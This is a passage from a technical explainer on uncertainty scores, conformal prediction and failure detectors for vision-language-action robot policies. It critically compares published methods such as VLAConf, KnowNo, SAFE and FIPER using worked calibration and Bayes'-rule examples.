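because the products of different flips $c_r$ average out to zero. Averaging over 64 values makes the estimate fairly steady, usually between 0.21 and 0.29 for $n=4$.

The $1/n$ result is exact only for identical moments, and real camera images never repeat exactly. The network gives similar outputs for similar features, so the score still reflects an approximate count. The step number matters because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but suggests a failure after the lift.

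### From a count to a success probability

VLAConf takes the average or the highest score so far, $u$, and converts it to a success probability with Platt scaling. It fits a single curve for the whole score, rather than one for each movement dimension, and a higher score can never give a higher probability. Suppose the curve is $1/(1+e^{4u-3})$ and the score is averaged over the 64 values. A situation with four similar examples ($u=0.25$) then gets a success probability of 0.88, and one with a single similar example ($u=1$) gets 0.27.

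For π0.5, Huang and colleagues fitted the curve to 50 episodes from each of three LIBERO suites and tested it on the other 450. At a success rate of about 91%, 50 episodes contain only four or five failures. The table gives the averages halfway through the episode. Deep SVDD is another method that learns what successful episodes look like.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
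| Constant forecaster | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression on features | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.057 | 0.096 | 0.571 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

VLAConf has the worst ECE of the four but by far the best discrimination. It also adds almost no computing time. With OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, it took 65 ms per estimate, compared with 713 ms for averaging over reworded instructions.

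The AUROC of 0.876 may be too high, though. As in Zollo and Zemel's tests, the halfway point of a failed episode tends to come at a later step, when few demonstrations were still under way. A score that depends on the step number could rise for that reason alone. Much of the improvement does depend on the step number, since removing it raised π0.5's Brier score from 0.067 to 0.088. Huang and colleagues call these results retrospective.

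Before the first movement, VLAConf's average Brier score was 0.082. A constant forecast equal to each suite's success rate would have scored 0.079.

The results on a physical arm are also weaker than they look.

| Task | Successes | VLAConf's Brier score | Constant forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Toy duck into a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Folding a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

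The last column is calculated from the success rates. On the physical arm, VLAConf did worse than the constant forecaster on all three tasks, and Huang and colleagues don't report an AUROC. They still conclude that the signal remains informative there.

Another experiment tested whether VLAConf could be used to decide when to hand control to a stronger policy. In 300 episodes of LIBERO's goal suite, π0.5 succeeded 88.7% of the time on its own. When the stronger policy briefly took over in the 10% of episodes with the lowest confidence, the success rate rose to 94.7%, or 18 more successes from 30 handovers. With random handovers in 9% of episodes, it was 89.7%.

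The success rate was about the same with handovers in 30% of episodes (92.0%) as with handovers in all of them (92.3%), so some interruptions may have spoiled attempts that were going well. Choosing the episodes also relied on complete recordings of π0.5 working alone, which a robot wouldn't have when deciding whether to hand over.

### Disagreement between two policies

Two policies trained on the same demonstrations should agree where the data leave little doubt and may differ elsewhere. Römer and colleagues fine-tune one pretrained model twice on the same data, in a different order each time. As one of the resulting policies generates an action chunk, they compare its velocity at each step with the other policy's velocity at the same point.

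They prove that these differences determine how far apart the two policies' action distributions are. If $u^1$ and $u^2$ are the exact velocity fields of two distributions $p^1$ and $p^2$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^1\,\|\,p^2)=\int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert u^1_s(x_s)-u^2_s(x_s)\rVert^2\big]\,ds .$$

The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit. Time $s$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished chunk), and $x_s$ is the first policy's partly finished chunk. The weight $s/(1-s)$ rises from 0.25 at $s=0.2$ to 4 at $s=0.8$, so the same difference in velocity counts 16 times as much at the later time.

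The resulting score, velocity-field disagreement (VFD), avoids the main problem with repeated sampling. If both policies have learned that either rim is acceptable, their velocity fields match and the score is near zero, even though sampled chunks would vary widely.

Römer and colleagues used VFD to detect failures in two simulated settings and on a physical arm. They report a balanced accuracy of 72% for VFD and 64% for the best alternative. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. On the physical arm, VFD flagged 60% of failures and 13% of successes, and it added 89 ms to the 170 ms needed to compute a chunk.

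They also used VFD to decide which demonstrations to collect. Their procedure, SAVE, mostly collects demonstrations for tasks and starting positions where the two policies disagree. With SmolVLA on LIBERO's long tasks, SAVE needed 50% fewer demonstrations than random selection to reach the same success rate, and 22% fewer than the strongest alternative, GU, which is based on the spread of the two policies' actions. On a physical arm, 150 demonstrations chosen with VFD led to an average success rate of 47%, compared with 39% for the next best method.

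### A demonstration count does as well

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) repeated the SmolVLA experiments with the original code. SAVE with VFD again beat random selection, with a final success rate of 61.9% against 54.7%. But GU reached 64.4%, so the 22% saving over GU was not reproduced. With three training runs per method, it is still uncertain whether VFD or GU performs better.

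They also found a simple explanation for why VFD can predict which tasks a policy will fail. At the start, seven of the ten tasks had no training demonstrations and the policy almost always failed them, so any score that could recognize those tasks would do well. Counting each task's demonstrations gave a rank correlation with task success of 0.82, compared with 0.75 for low disagreement.

Within a single task, VFD's AUROC was only 0.55, partly because the scores used just the first image. After ten rounds of training, 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts from the same starting position, and no score based on the first image can predict that variation.

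Keller and colleagues propose a score that needs only one policy. It compares the policy's features for the current image and instruction with those of the training demonstrations, and ranges from near 0 for a familiar situation to 1 for one far from all the demonstrations. The score predicted task success about as well as VFD and was up to 50 times faster. Its best within-task AUROC was 0.61.

### Small random changes to the weights

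A developer can make altered copies of a policy instead of training a second one. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) add small random changes to some of the policy's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The original and four altered copies each generate a chunk from the same random starting numbers, and the score is the variance of their actions. If the five versions lower the gripper by 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 cm, the variance is 0.004 cm². If they lower it by 2, 5, −1, 3 and 1 cm, the variance is 4 cm².

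The new method had an average AUROC of 0.866 with π0.5 across 12 altered LIBERO suites of 500 episodes each, compared with 0.814 for the variance of repeatedly sampled chunks. It scored higher in every suite. Its lowest result was 0.640, in a suite with moved objects where π0.5 succeeded in only 21% of episodes. Repeated sampling scored 0.484 there, slightly worse than chance.

The advantage depends partly on how the comparison method measures spread. When it used the entropy of the sampled hand positions instead of their variance, it had an average AUROC of 0.843 and beat the altered copies in six of the 12 suites.

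The method requires no training, but someone has to choose the size of the changes. On a physical arm, the AUROC was 0.75 with one setting and 0.40 with changes three times as large. Lee and Har chose the setting using 20 successful and 10 failed episodes, so the method still needed some labelled failures.

### Errors that repeat at every step

Moment propagation calculates how uncertainty about the weights affects the finished chunk, without running many altered policies. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies and corrects a flaw in an earlier version, BayesDiff.

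Suppose uncertain weights give the velocity an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the policy takes $T$ steps of length $1/T$. The policy uses the same weights throughout, so if the error is the same at each step, the errors add up to one full error with variance $\sigma^2$. BayesDiff in effect draws a new error at each step. Independent errors partly cancel, leaving a variance of

$$T \times \frac{\sigma^2}{T^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{T} .$$

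With 10 steps, the reported variance is a tenth of the true value, and with 100 steps it is a hundredth. A developer who adds steps to calculate the actions more precisely would therefore also make the policy look more certain.

The corrected method, CoMP, tracks how the partly finished chunk depends on the weights. In three simulated tasks, its variance estimate was within 0.2% of the value found by drawing 6,000 sets of weights, while BayesDiff's estimate was only 6% to 23% of that value. On nine LIBERO tasks, the better of CoMP's two versions detected failures with 79.4% accuracy, the highest of the methods that need no further policy training. In the other set of tests, ensembles of two trained policies did better.

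CoMP took 1.85 seconds per decision with π0.5 and 3.38 seconds with SmolVLA. These delays may be acceptable for choosing demonstrations but are far too long for placing a bowl on a moving plate.

### Unfamiliar scenes that cause no trouble

Except for repeated sampling, these methods assume that a policy is more likely to fail where its training data give it little guidance. That is often true, but a robot trained on white bowls may lift a blue one just as easily, and it may drop a white one because it is wet. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point about novelty in general.

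In two of Lee and Har's suites, the objects had new colours, textures or sizes, but π0.5 succeeded in 97.8% and 93.6% of episodes. On long tasks with altered objects, a detector that measured the distance from familiar features had an AUROC of 0.36, which means it tended to score successful episodes as less familiar than failed ones.

Römer and colleagues found many false alarms when they changed the camera position, lighting, background and other conditions in LIBERO. Two detectors that only look for unusual observations flagged 99% of failures, but they also flagged 63% and 65% of successes. VFD, which measures disagreement between policies, flagged 92% of failures and 34% of successes. Disagreement is evidently more closely related to failure than novelty is, because two policies can agree on how to handle a scene that neither has seen.

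Novelty can still be a good warning sign in a narrow setting. Lee and Har trained a physical arm with a green cup and then had it move a black one. A novelty detector had an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.862 for the altered copies. The test had only one task and one kind of change, so unfamiliar features may have been closely tied to failure. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) allows for brief, harmless novelty by looking for several unfamiliar observations in a row.

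Failures in familiar conditions are harder to detect. Römer and colleagues also tested a simulated task, pushing a T-shaped block into place, without changing the conditions. The policy failed 80% of the time, but VFD flagged only 38% of those failures, and one of the novelty detectors flagged 15%.

### Which scores are probabilities?

Only VLAConf outputs a success probability, and only after the fit to labelled episodes.

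| Method | Output | Success probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Variance or entropy of actions | No |
| VLAConf before Platt scaling | Inverse count of similar examples | No |
| VLAConf after Platt scaling | Number from 0 to 1 | Yes |
| Velocity-field disagreement | Distance between action distributions | No |
| Comparison with training features | Number from 0 to 1 | No |
| Altered weights | Variance of actions | No |
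| Moment propagation | Variance of actions | No |

Keller and colleagues' feature comparison gives a score from 0 to 1, but they compute it without using episode outcomes, so a value of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30% chance of failure.

A developer could use Platt scaling to convert any of the other scores into a probability. The fit also tests whether unfamiliarity predicts failure for the developer's robot. If it doesn't, the fitted curve is nearly flat, and the robot gets nearly the same probability every time.

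The fit may not carry over to new conditions, and Huang and colleagues fitted a new curve for each altered version of LIBERO. Refitting didn't always work. In one version, π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of episodes, and VLAConf's ECE and Brier score were both 0.034, the same as the failure rate. A program that always predicted certain success would get the same scores. VLAConf's negative log-likelihood was 0.94, worse than the roughly 0.15 from always predicting a 96.6% chance of success.

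## What does conformal prediction guarantee about a robot's decisions?

Conformal prediction can guarantee that a list of options includes the correct one in at least a chosen percentage of cases, such as 90%, averaged over cases like those used to set it up. It doesn't give the probability that the robot's next action will succeed. The method uses past cases to set a threshold on almost any score, whether or not the score is a probability, so developers can add it to an existing policy.

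### The 18th smallest of 19 scores

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes split conformal prediction, the most widely used version of the method. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the drawer, but there are two bowls on the table. A language model lists possible next steps, such as picking up the white bowl or the blue one, and gives each a probability that may be badly calibrated. A developer who accepts a 10% error rate would proceed as follows.

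1. Collect cases that the model was not trained on, and label the correct option in each. Here there are 19.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. The brackets mean rounding up, $n$ is the number of cases and $\alpha$ is the error rate. With $n=19$ and $\alpha=0.1$, $k = 20 \times 0.9 = 18$.
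4. In a new case, keep every option for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the threshold.

If the 18th smallest score is 0.70, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30. If the white bowl gets 0.48 and the blue bowl 0.37, it keeps both. If the white bowl gets 0.85, it keeps only the white bowl.

The correct option in the new case also has a score, which is still unknown. If the 20 cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely, this score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. In 18 of those places it is no higher than the threshold, so the list includes the correct option with a probability of 18/20, or 90%. Ties can only raise this probability, and the result holds even if the model is inaccurate.

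However, an inaccurate model makes the lists less useful. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random scores satisfy the guarantee, because the method then keeps a large random selection of options. A robot could also reach 90% by listing every option in 90% of cases and none in the rest, which, like the constant forecaster, would meet the standard without distinguishing between cases.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. With any particular set, the true coverage (the share of new cases in which the list includes the correct option) may be higher or lower. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the exact distribution of this coverage. With 19 scores and a 10% target error rate, there is about an 8% chance that the true coverage is below 80%.

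### A planner that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model. Its system, KnowNo, has the model write four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses among the five in a multiple-choice question, and the probability it assigns to each letter is used as the confidence in that option. This avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on length.

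If only one option passes the threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose. For example, if a person tells the robot to place the bowl in the microwave and the counter holds a metal bowl and a plastic one, the robot should ask which bowl they mean.

Ren and colleagues calibrated KnowNo on 400 cases. They made the threshold strict enough that their particular calibration set had a 99% chance of giving the promised coverage. To promise 85% coverage, they had to aim for an average of about 89%.

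Plans with several steps need another change, because what the robot sees at one step depends on what it did before. Ren and colleagues treat a whole plan as one case and score it as 1 minus the lowest probability given to the correct option at any step. If the correct options at three steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The guarantee then covers all the steps together.

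In the main simulated experiment, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls according to instructions with vague names, numbers or positions. The target success rate was 85%, and each setting had 200 trials. KnowNo came closer to the target overall than any of the five alternatives. One alternative, Simple Set, adds options in order from most to least probable until their stated probabilities sum to the target. At some success levels, KnowNo needed up to 24% less human help than Simple Set.

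The table shows two tests on physical robots. In the first, an arm sorted toy food by a person's preferences, with a target of 75%. In the second, a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%.

| Test and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials in which the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Food, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
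| Food, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met both targets for correct plans, but only with a lot of help. Without help, the food-sorting robot planned correctly in 41% of trials. The 76% comes from 50 trials, so its 95% Wilson interval runs from 63% to 86%, which is consistent with the target but weak evidence that the true rate meets it.

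In the kitchen, the plan was correct in 87% of trials, but the robot completed the task in 76%. About one in eight correct plans therefore failed, for instance because of a bad grasp. Ren and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen step.

The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the cases in which the robot acts without asking. Suppose that in 60 of 100 cases the robot is left with one option and acts on it, and in the other 40 it is left with several and asks. If the correct option is always among the several, and the single option is correct in 50 of the 60 cases, overall coverage is 90%, but the robot is right in only 83% of the cases in which it acts without asking.

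### Ambiguous instructions and tasks the robot can't do

A person's answer doesn't help if the robot can't do any version of the task. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) therefore applies conformal prediction to movements the policy has proposed. The policy generates ten action sequences, a world model predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model describes the results in words. The system merges identical descriptions, adds "none of the above" as an option, and has the vision-language model give each option a probability.

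If only one movement passes the threshold, the robot makes it. If several options pass, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" passes, the robot asks a person to take over the controls, and the policy later learns from the corrections.

The vision-language model tends to be too confident when every proposed movement does the same thing. For example, all ten might put a block in the right-hand hole when the instruction was to use the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand. Yuan and colleagues have the model list what the user might mean, with probabilities, then judge the movements for each meaning. If there is a 10% chance that the user is left-handed, about 10% of the probability goes to "none of the above".

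For each task, they calibrated the system to a target of 85% using 80 pairs of a starting image and an instruction, half of them ambiguous. The table gives success rates on two tasks with a physical arm, with each rate based on 20 trials.

| Method | Cup, clear | Cup, ambiguous | Block, clear | Block, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| Vision-language model chooses, uncalibrated | 80% | 50% | 65% | 40% |
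| Calibrated threshold and questions | 85% | 65% | 70% | 55% |
| After learning from corrections | 90% | 80% | 75% | 70% |

Calibration and questions helped most with ambiguous instructions, but each 15-point gain is a difference of only three trials. The system also needed less human control than the alternatives. On the cup task, a person intervened for 6% of the steps, compared with 16% for a method that asks for help when several copies of the policy disagree.

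The final success rates average 85% for the cup, 72.5% for the block and 67.5% for a simulated task. These rates count only completed tasks, while the guarantee is about whether the list includes every correct option, and a justified request for help counts towards meeting it. The success rate can therefore fall below 85% without breaking the guarantee. Reaching 85% doesn't confirm the guarantee either, although Yuan and colleagues take the cup result as support for it. They also measured coverage directly and report at least 85% with their preferred way of computing the probabilities.

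The guarantee assumes that the world model's predictions and the descriptions are correct. If the world model shows the bowl rising after a missed grasp, the list can include the movement that looks correct, and the robot will still fail.

### A limit on the distance from a demonstration

Policies such as π0 output continuous movements rather than choosing from a short list of answers. *ReconVLA* (Chen, Lyu and Beksi, 2026) described a system that applies conformal prediction to a policy's action outputs and to the robot's states. The current version of the paper, retitled *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026), makes narrower claims and uses conformal prediction only for the actions.

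π0 proposes ten action chunks, and a small network predicts how far each may lie from what a demonstrator did. The network aims for a value $f(x)$ that the true distance $d$ exceeds only 10% of the time. The conformal step computes $d - f(x)$ for held-out demonstrations and uses the results to find a correction $q$, in the same way as the threshold above. The guarantee is then

$$P\big(d \le f(x) + q\big) \ge 0.9 .$$

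Before the correction, the limit held for 89.4% of held-out action chunks, and afterwards it held for 90.0%.

The robot executes the first action of the chunk with the lowest limit. On LIBERO's object suite, this raised π0's success rate from 56% to 73% over 300 episodes, while picking one of the ten chunks at random gave 57%. Conformal prediction didn't contribute to the gain, because its correction adds the same number to all ten limits and so can't change which one is lowest.

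Lyu and colleagues note that the guarantee covers a single proposed chunk, not the chunk the robot selects or a whole episode. Choosing the chunk with the lowest of ten limits favours chunks whose limits are too low.

Even for a single chunk, the guarantee covers whether the robot's actions are close to a demonstration, not whether they succeed. The demonstrators' actions differed more from each other (an average distance of 0.272) than the policy's did from theirs (0.158), so a large distance may mean that the robot has found another good way to do the task.

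*ReconVLA* also claimed to extend conformal prediction to the robot's states. *SentryVLA* still monitors the policy's internal features for unusual values, but Lyu and colleagues say this monitor is not a conformal predictor. Its threshold comes from validation episodes and has no formal guarantee.

### 99% on easy tasks and 54% on hard ones

An average of 90% can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose a fifth of a robot's tasks are hard. If the list includes the correct option in 99% of the easy tasks and 54% of the hard ones, the overall coverage is

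$$0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.54 = 0.90 .$$

The guarantee holds exactly, but in nearly half of the hard tasks the correct option isn't on the list.

A single threshold tends to produce this pattern. On easy tasks, the model usually gives the correct option a probability far above the threshold, so most of the permitted errors fall on hard tasks. Angelopoulos and Bates describe this as a known weakness of the simple score used in the bowl example.

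If the robot can recognize hard tasks in advance, the developer can set a separate threshold for them. With 100 calibration cases, 20 of them hard, the threshold for hard tasks would be the 19th smallest of those 20 scores. Coverage would be at least 90% in both groups, but the robot would list more options on hard tasks and ask more questions. Each group also needs enough cases. With a 10% error rate and only eight cases, the threshold would have to be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the robot would have to keep every option.

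Nobody can usefully continue this division down to single cases without making assumptions about the data. *Marginally Useful* (Cotton, 2026) cites a 2014 proof by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman for predictions of a continuous quantity, such as where the bowl will land. The proof shows that a method that guarantees coverage in every individual case without such assumptions must give intervals of infinite average length almost everywhere. A useful probability for this particular grasp therefore always rests on some assumption, such as that similar images lead to similar outcomes.

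Cotton adds that if a program predicts where the bowl will land and attaches the same error distribution every time, its expected negative log-likelihood is worse than the best possible by the mutual information between the error and the input. This quantity measures how much the input reveals about the likely size and direction of the error. More calibration data can't reduce the gap.

The program can produce better intervals by dividing each error by its predicted size before the conformal step. If the threshold is then 1.6, a predicted error of 1 cm gives an interval of ±1.6 cm and a predicted error of 4 cm gives ±6.4 cm. The improvement comes from predicting which cases are hard, and conformal prediction doesn't do this itself.

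### What happens in a different kitchen?

The ranking argument fails if the new case isn't like the calibration cases. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that if the probability of every event changes by at most $\rho$, the guarantee weakens by at most $\rho$. For example, if one case in five now comes from an unfamiliar kitchen and the rest are as before, a 90% guarantee falls to no less than 70%. But if the robot moves to the new kitchen for good, $\rho$ could be close to 1, which leaves no guarantee.

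Robots are especially prone to such changes. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how operators behave. Using conformal prediction can itself change the data. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that new safety margins make a system act differently, and that the guarantee may not hold for the new behaviour. For a similar reason, Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after retraining their policy.

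*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a conformal threshold works under such changes. It starts from the SAFE failure detector, which raises an alarm when the predicted risk of failure crosses a threshold. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from successful episodes, so that at most a chosen share of successes should trigger a false alarm. The paper calibrates the detector on LIBERO's position suite and tests it on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the scenes and instructions.

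The F1 score combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of failures caught). With a false-alarm limit of 10%, the detector for π0 had a reported F1 score of 0.807. It caught essentially every failure, so its precision was about 0.807 / (2 − 0.807) = 0.68. The test had 860 failures and 1,546 successes, so the detector raised about 410 false alarms, or 27% of successful episodes instead of the guaranteed maximum of 10%.

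Their remedy, SAFECAST, prepares the detector for such changes. They put irrelevant objects in the original scenes or reworded the instructions, ran the policy again, and added the new episodes to both the training and calibration data. The F1 score rose to 0.895, which corresponds to a false alarm rate of about 13% on successful episodes, a large improvement but still above the limit.

On a physical arm, the detector missed most failures. With the same 10% limit on false alarms, the F1 score for π0 rose from 0.169 to 0.303, which means that the detector went from catching roughly a tenth of failures to about a fifth. The limit doesn't guarantee how many failures the detector will catch. Calibration also used only 14 successful episodes from the original conditions and 9 from altered ones.

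The remedy depends on guessing which changes the robot will meet. Using a wider range of changes, including different lighting and table colours, generally worked less well than adding objects and rewording instructions. Rajaprakash and colleagues state that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee.

### Is an average guarantee better than a guess?

Defenders of conformal prediction can accept these limits and still argue that a robot needs some threshold, and that one with an explicit error rate is better than a guessed one.

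In the food-sorting task, KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps. Simple Set, which uses the language model's probabilities without calibrating them, asked at 87% with a nominal target of 75%. To match KnowNo's error rate in simulation, Ren and colleagues had to lower Simple Set's target to 58%, so the model's own probabilities were a poor guide to how often it would be wrong. When they used GPT-3.5, which favoured answers labelled D and E, KnowNo still produced a correct plan in 87% of the kitchen cases, but it asked for help in 86% of them, compared with 67% with the original model.

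Part of this advantage comes from using labelled outcomes. After Ren and colleagues tuned Simple Set in simulation, it also produced correct plans in 76% of the food-sorting trials, although it still asked more often. Cotton, who criticizes how people interpret conformal prediction, accepts that the guarantee is genuine and says the method is often ideal for making shortlists. That seems right for robots too. A conformal threshold is a good way to decide which bowls to ask about, but a robot deciding whether to lower its gripper needs a success probability for that grasp.

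An explicit error rate also gives the operator something to check. If a detector with a 10% limit raises false alarms in 27% of successful episodes, conditions have probably changed and the robot needs recalibrating. A guessed threshold has no promised rate to compare with the 27%.

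## What does an alarm from a failure detector tell the operator?

An alarm from a failure detector means that failure has become more likely, but how likely also depends on how often the robot fails overall. If the robot rarely fails, most alarms will be false even when the detector is good. Published results can also make a detector look better than it is, because many detector scores rise with time and failed episodes usually last longer than successful ones.

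### Detectors trained on successes and failures

The detector in *SAFE* takes the policy's internal features at each decision and turns them into a failure score. It comes in two versions. The MLP version is a small network $g$ that processes each step's features $e_\tau$ separately and adds up the results:

$$s_t=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big).$$

The S-shaped function $\sigma$ keeps each term between 0 and 1, so the score can only rise during an episode. The LSTM version has a memory of earlier steps and outputs a single number between 0 and 1. Training raises the scores in failed episodes and lowers them in successful ones. Every step of a failed episode gets the label "failure", so nobody has to mark when the failure began.

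Park, Li and colleagues criticize this labelling in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) because it counts all the good movements before a mistake as failures, such as when a robot grasps a carrot properly but then fails to place it in the bowl. Their method requires only that the highest score in a failed episode exceed the highest score in a successful one, and that scores within a failed episode be higher after their sharpest rise than before it. They report a balanced accuracy up to 11.7 points higher than the best earlier classifier's.

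SAFE sets its conformal threshold from successful episodes, and the threshold changes over the course of the episode.

The tests include tasks that the detector did not train on. For LIBERO's long tasks, SAFE trains on seven and holds out three. On a physical Franka arm, it holds out three of 13 tasks, each with 30 successes and 30 failures. Averaged over four simulated combinations of policy and benchmark, the AUROC on new tasks was 0.78 for SAFE's MLP version and 0.77 for its LSTM version. The best alternative, which compares the features with those from past successes and failures, reached 0.74. All three scored between 0.81 and 0.82 on the training tasks, so SAFE's advantage is on new tasks. SAFE adds less than a millisecond per decision.

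### Detectors that use only successes

Failures are hard to collect and come in many forms, so some developers train detectors on successful episodes alone. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents one such detector, FAIL-Detect. Its best score, logpZO, uses a network that learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into normally distributed numbers. The score is the sum of the squares of the network's outputs, which tend to be far from zero when an observation is unfamiliar. As in SAFE, the threshold changes over time and comes from successful episodes.

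FAIL-Detect was tested on four simulated tasks and on two tasks for a two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Some tests changed the conditions, for instance by moving the camera up 10 cm mid-episode. Balanced accuracy averaged about 75% in simulation and 74% on the robot. These averages use the best score for each setting, which a developer wouldn't know in advance.

On the robot, thresholds set under ordinary conditions sometimes led to alarms in every episode under new conditions. Xu and colleagues note that even the successful episodes under new conditions were often slow and jerky, and suggest that some should perhaps count as failures.

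An alarm from FIPER, the method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, means that two scores are high at once. One measures how unfamiliar the recent observations are, and the other is the entropy of many action chunks that the policy generates for the same observation. FIPER sums each score over a short window of recent steps and sets its thresholds using 50 successful episodes per task in simulation and ten on physical robots.

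The table gives average results over five tasks.

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures flagged | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Separate percentile at each step | 92% | 35% |
| Both scores are high | Conformal band | 72% | 16% |
| Either score is high | Separate percentile at each step | 100% | 95% |

FIPER's main results use the kind of threshold in the first row, which its guarantee on false alarms doesn't cover. FIPER flagged an average of 35% of successes across nominal false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%. A threshold that 5% of successful episodes exceed at each step can easily flag far more than 5% of them overall, because different episodes can cross it at different times. The conformal band corrects for this, but it still flagged 16% of successes, which is above the nominal rates, probably because the tests include altered scenes.

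### The chance of failure after an alarm

A program that raises an alarm at random in 5% of episodes meets a 5% limit on false alarms, but it misses 95% of failures and its alarms carry no information about which episodes fail.

To calculate the chance of failure after an alarm, an operator needs three numbers. These are the share of episodes that fail, $f$, the share of failures that the detector flags, $d$, and the share of successes that it flags, $a$. Bayes' rule then gives

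$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{d f}{d f+a(1-f)} .$$

Suppose a detector flags 80% of failures and 5% of successes. The table shows what happens in 10,000 episodes.

| | 10% of episodes fail | 1% of episodes fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with an alarm | 800 | 80 |
| Successes with an alarm | 450 | 495 |
| Chance of failure after an alarm | 64% | 14% |
| Chance of failure without an alarm | 2.3% | 0.2% |

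Most of the detector's alarms are correct for the robot that fails more often, while most are false for the other robot. An alarm multiplies the odds of failure by $d/a = 16$ for both robots, but the odds before an alarm are 1 to 9 for the first and 1 to 99 for the second. If developers improve a policy without changing the detector, a larger share of the detector's alarms will be false.

Test sets often contain far more failures than ordinary use does. In SAFE's test on the Franka arm, half the episodes were failures. At that rate, an alarm from the detector in the example would mean a 94% chance of failure. FIPER detects 92% of failures and raises false alarms in 35% of successful episodes, so an alarm would mean a 72% chance of failure if half of all episodes fail, but only 23% if one in ten does.

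In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), the policy π0.5 failed in 135 of 2,772 episodes, or about 5%. At a strict threshold, the detector flagged 80% of the failures and 2.0% of the successes. That is about 108 correct alarms and 53 false ones, so an episode with an alarm had a 67% chance of being a failure. A looser threshold flagged 96% of the failures and 6.1% of the successes, which lowered that chance to 45%. It caught about 22 more failures but raised about 108 more false alarms.

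### Failed episodes last longer

In LIBERO, failed episodes run to the time limit, while successful ones end early. Li, Tan and colleagues (October 2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, showed how much this can distort a detector's results. They ran OpenVLA-OFT on 500 episodes of the position suite and counted how often the policy planned a new action chunk. The median count was 13 in successful episodes and 28 in failed ones. This count alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000.

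They then tested four detectors that each measure how much the policy's planned actions change under some condition. The table compares AUROC over the whole episode with AUROC over the first five planning steps, which every episode reached.

| Change in the planned actions | Whole episode | First five planning steps |
|---|---|---|
| When the instruction is reworded | 0.836 | 0.480 |
| When the image is slightly altered | 0.959 | 0.444 |
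| When internal activations are slightly altered | 1.000 | 0.539 |
| From one plan to the next | 1.000 | 0.629 |

A detector with no information about failure can still have an AUROC above 0.5 if failed episodes are longer than successful ones. Suppose it outputs a random number at each step, and its score for an episode is the highest of them. In a failed episode with 28 steps and a successful one with 13, the highest of the 41 numbers is equally likely to fall at any step. The failed episode therefore gets the higher score with a probability of 28/41, which gives an AUROC of 0.68. If the score is instead a running sum and every step adds 0.5, it reaches 14 in the failed episode and 6.5 in the successful one, so the AUROC is 1.

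The low AUROCs for the first five steps are weak evidence that the detectors are useless early on, because only 14 of the 500 episodes failed and every 95% interval includes 0.5. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the test with an extra mug in the scene, which led to 51 failures. In this test, the AUROCs over the first five steps ranged from 0.509 to 0.600. Only the detector that rewords the instruction was clearly better than chance, with an interval from 0.512 to 0.683.

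### Does length explain the published results?

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not audit published detectors. Whether a given result has the problem depends on how the study computed its scores.

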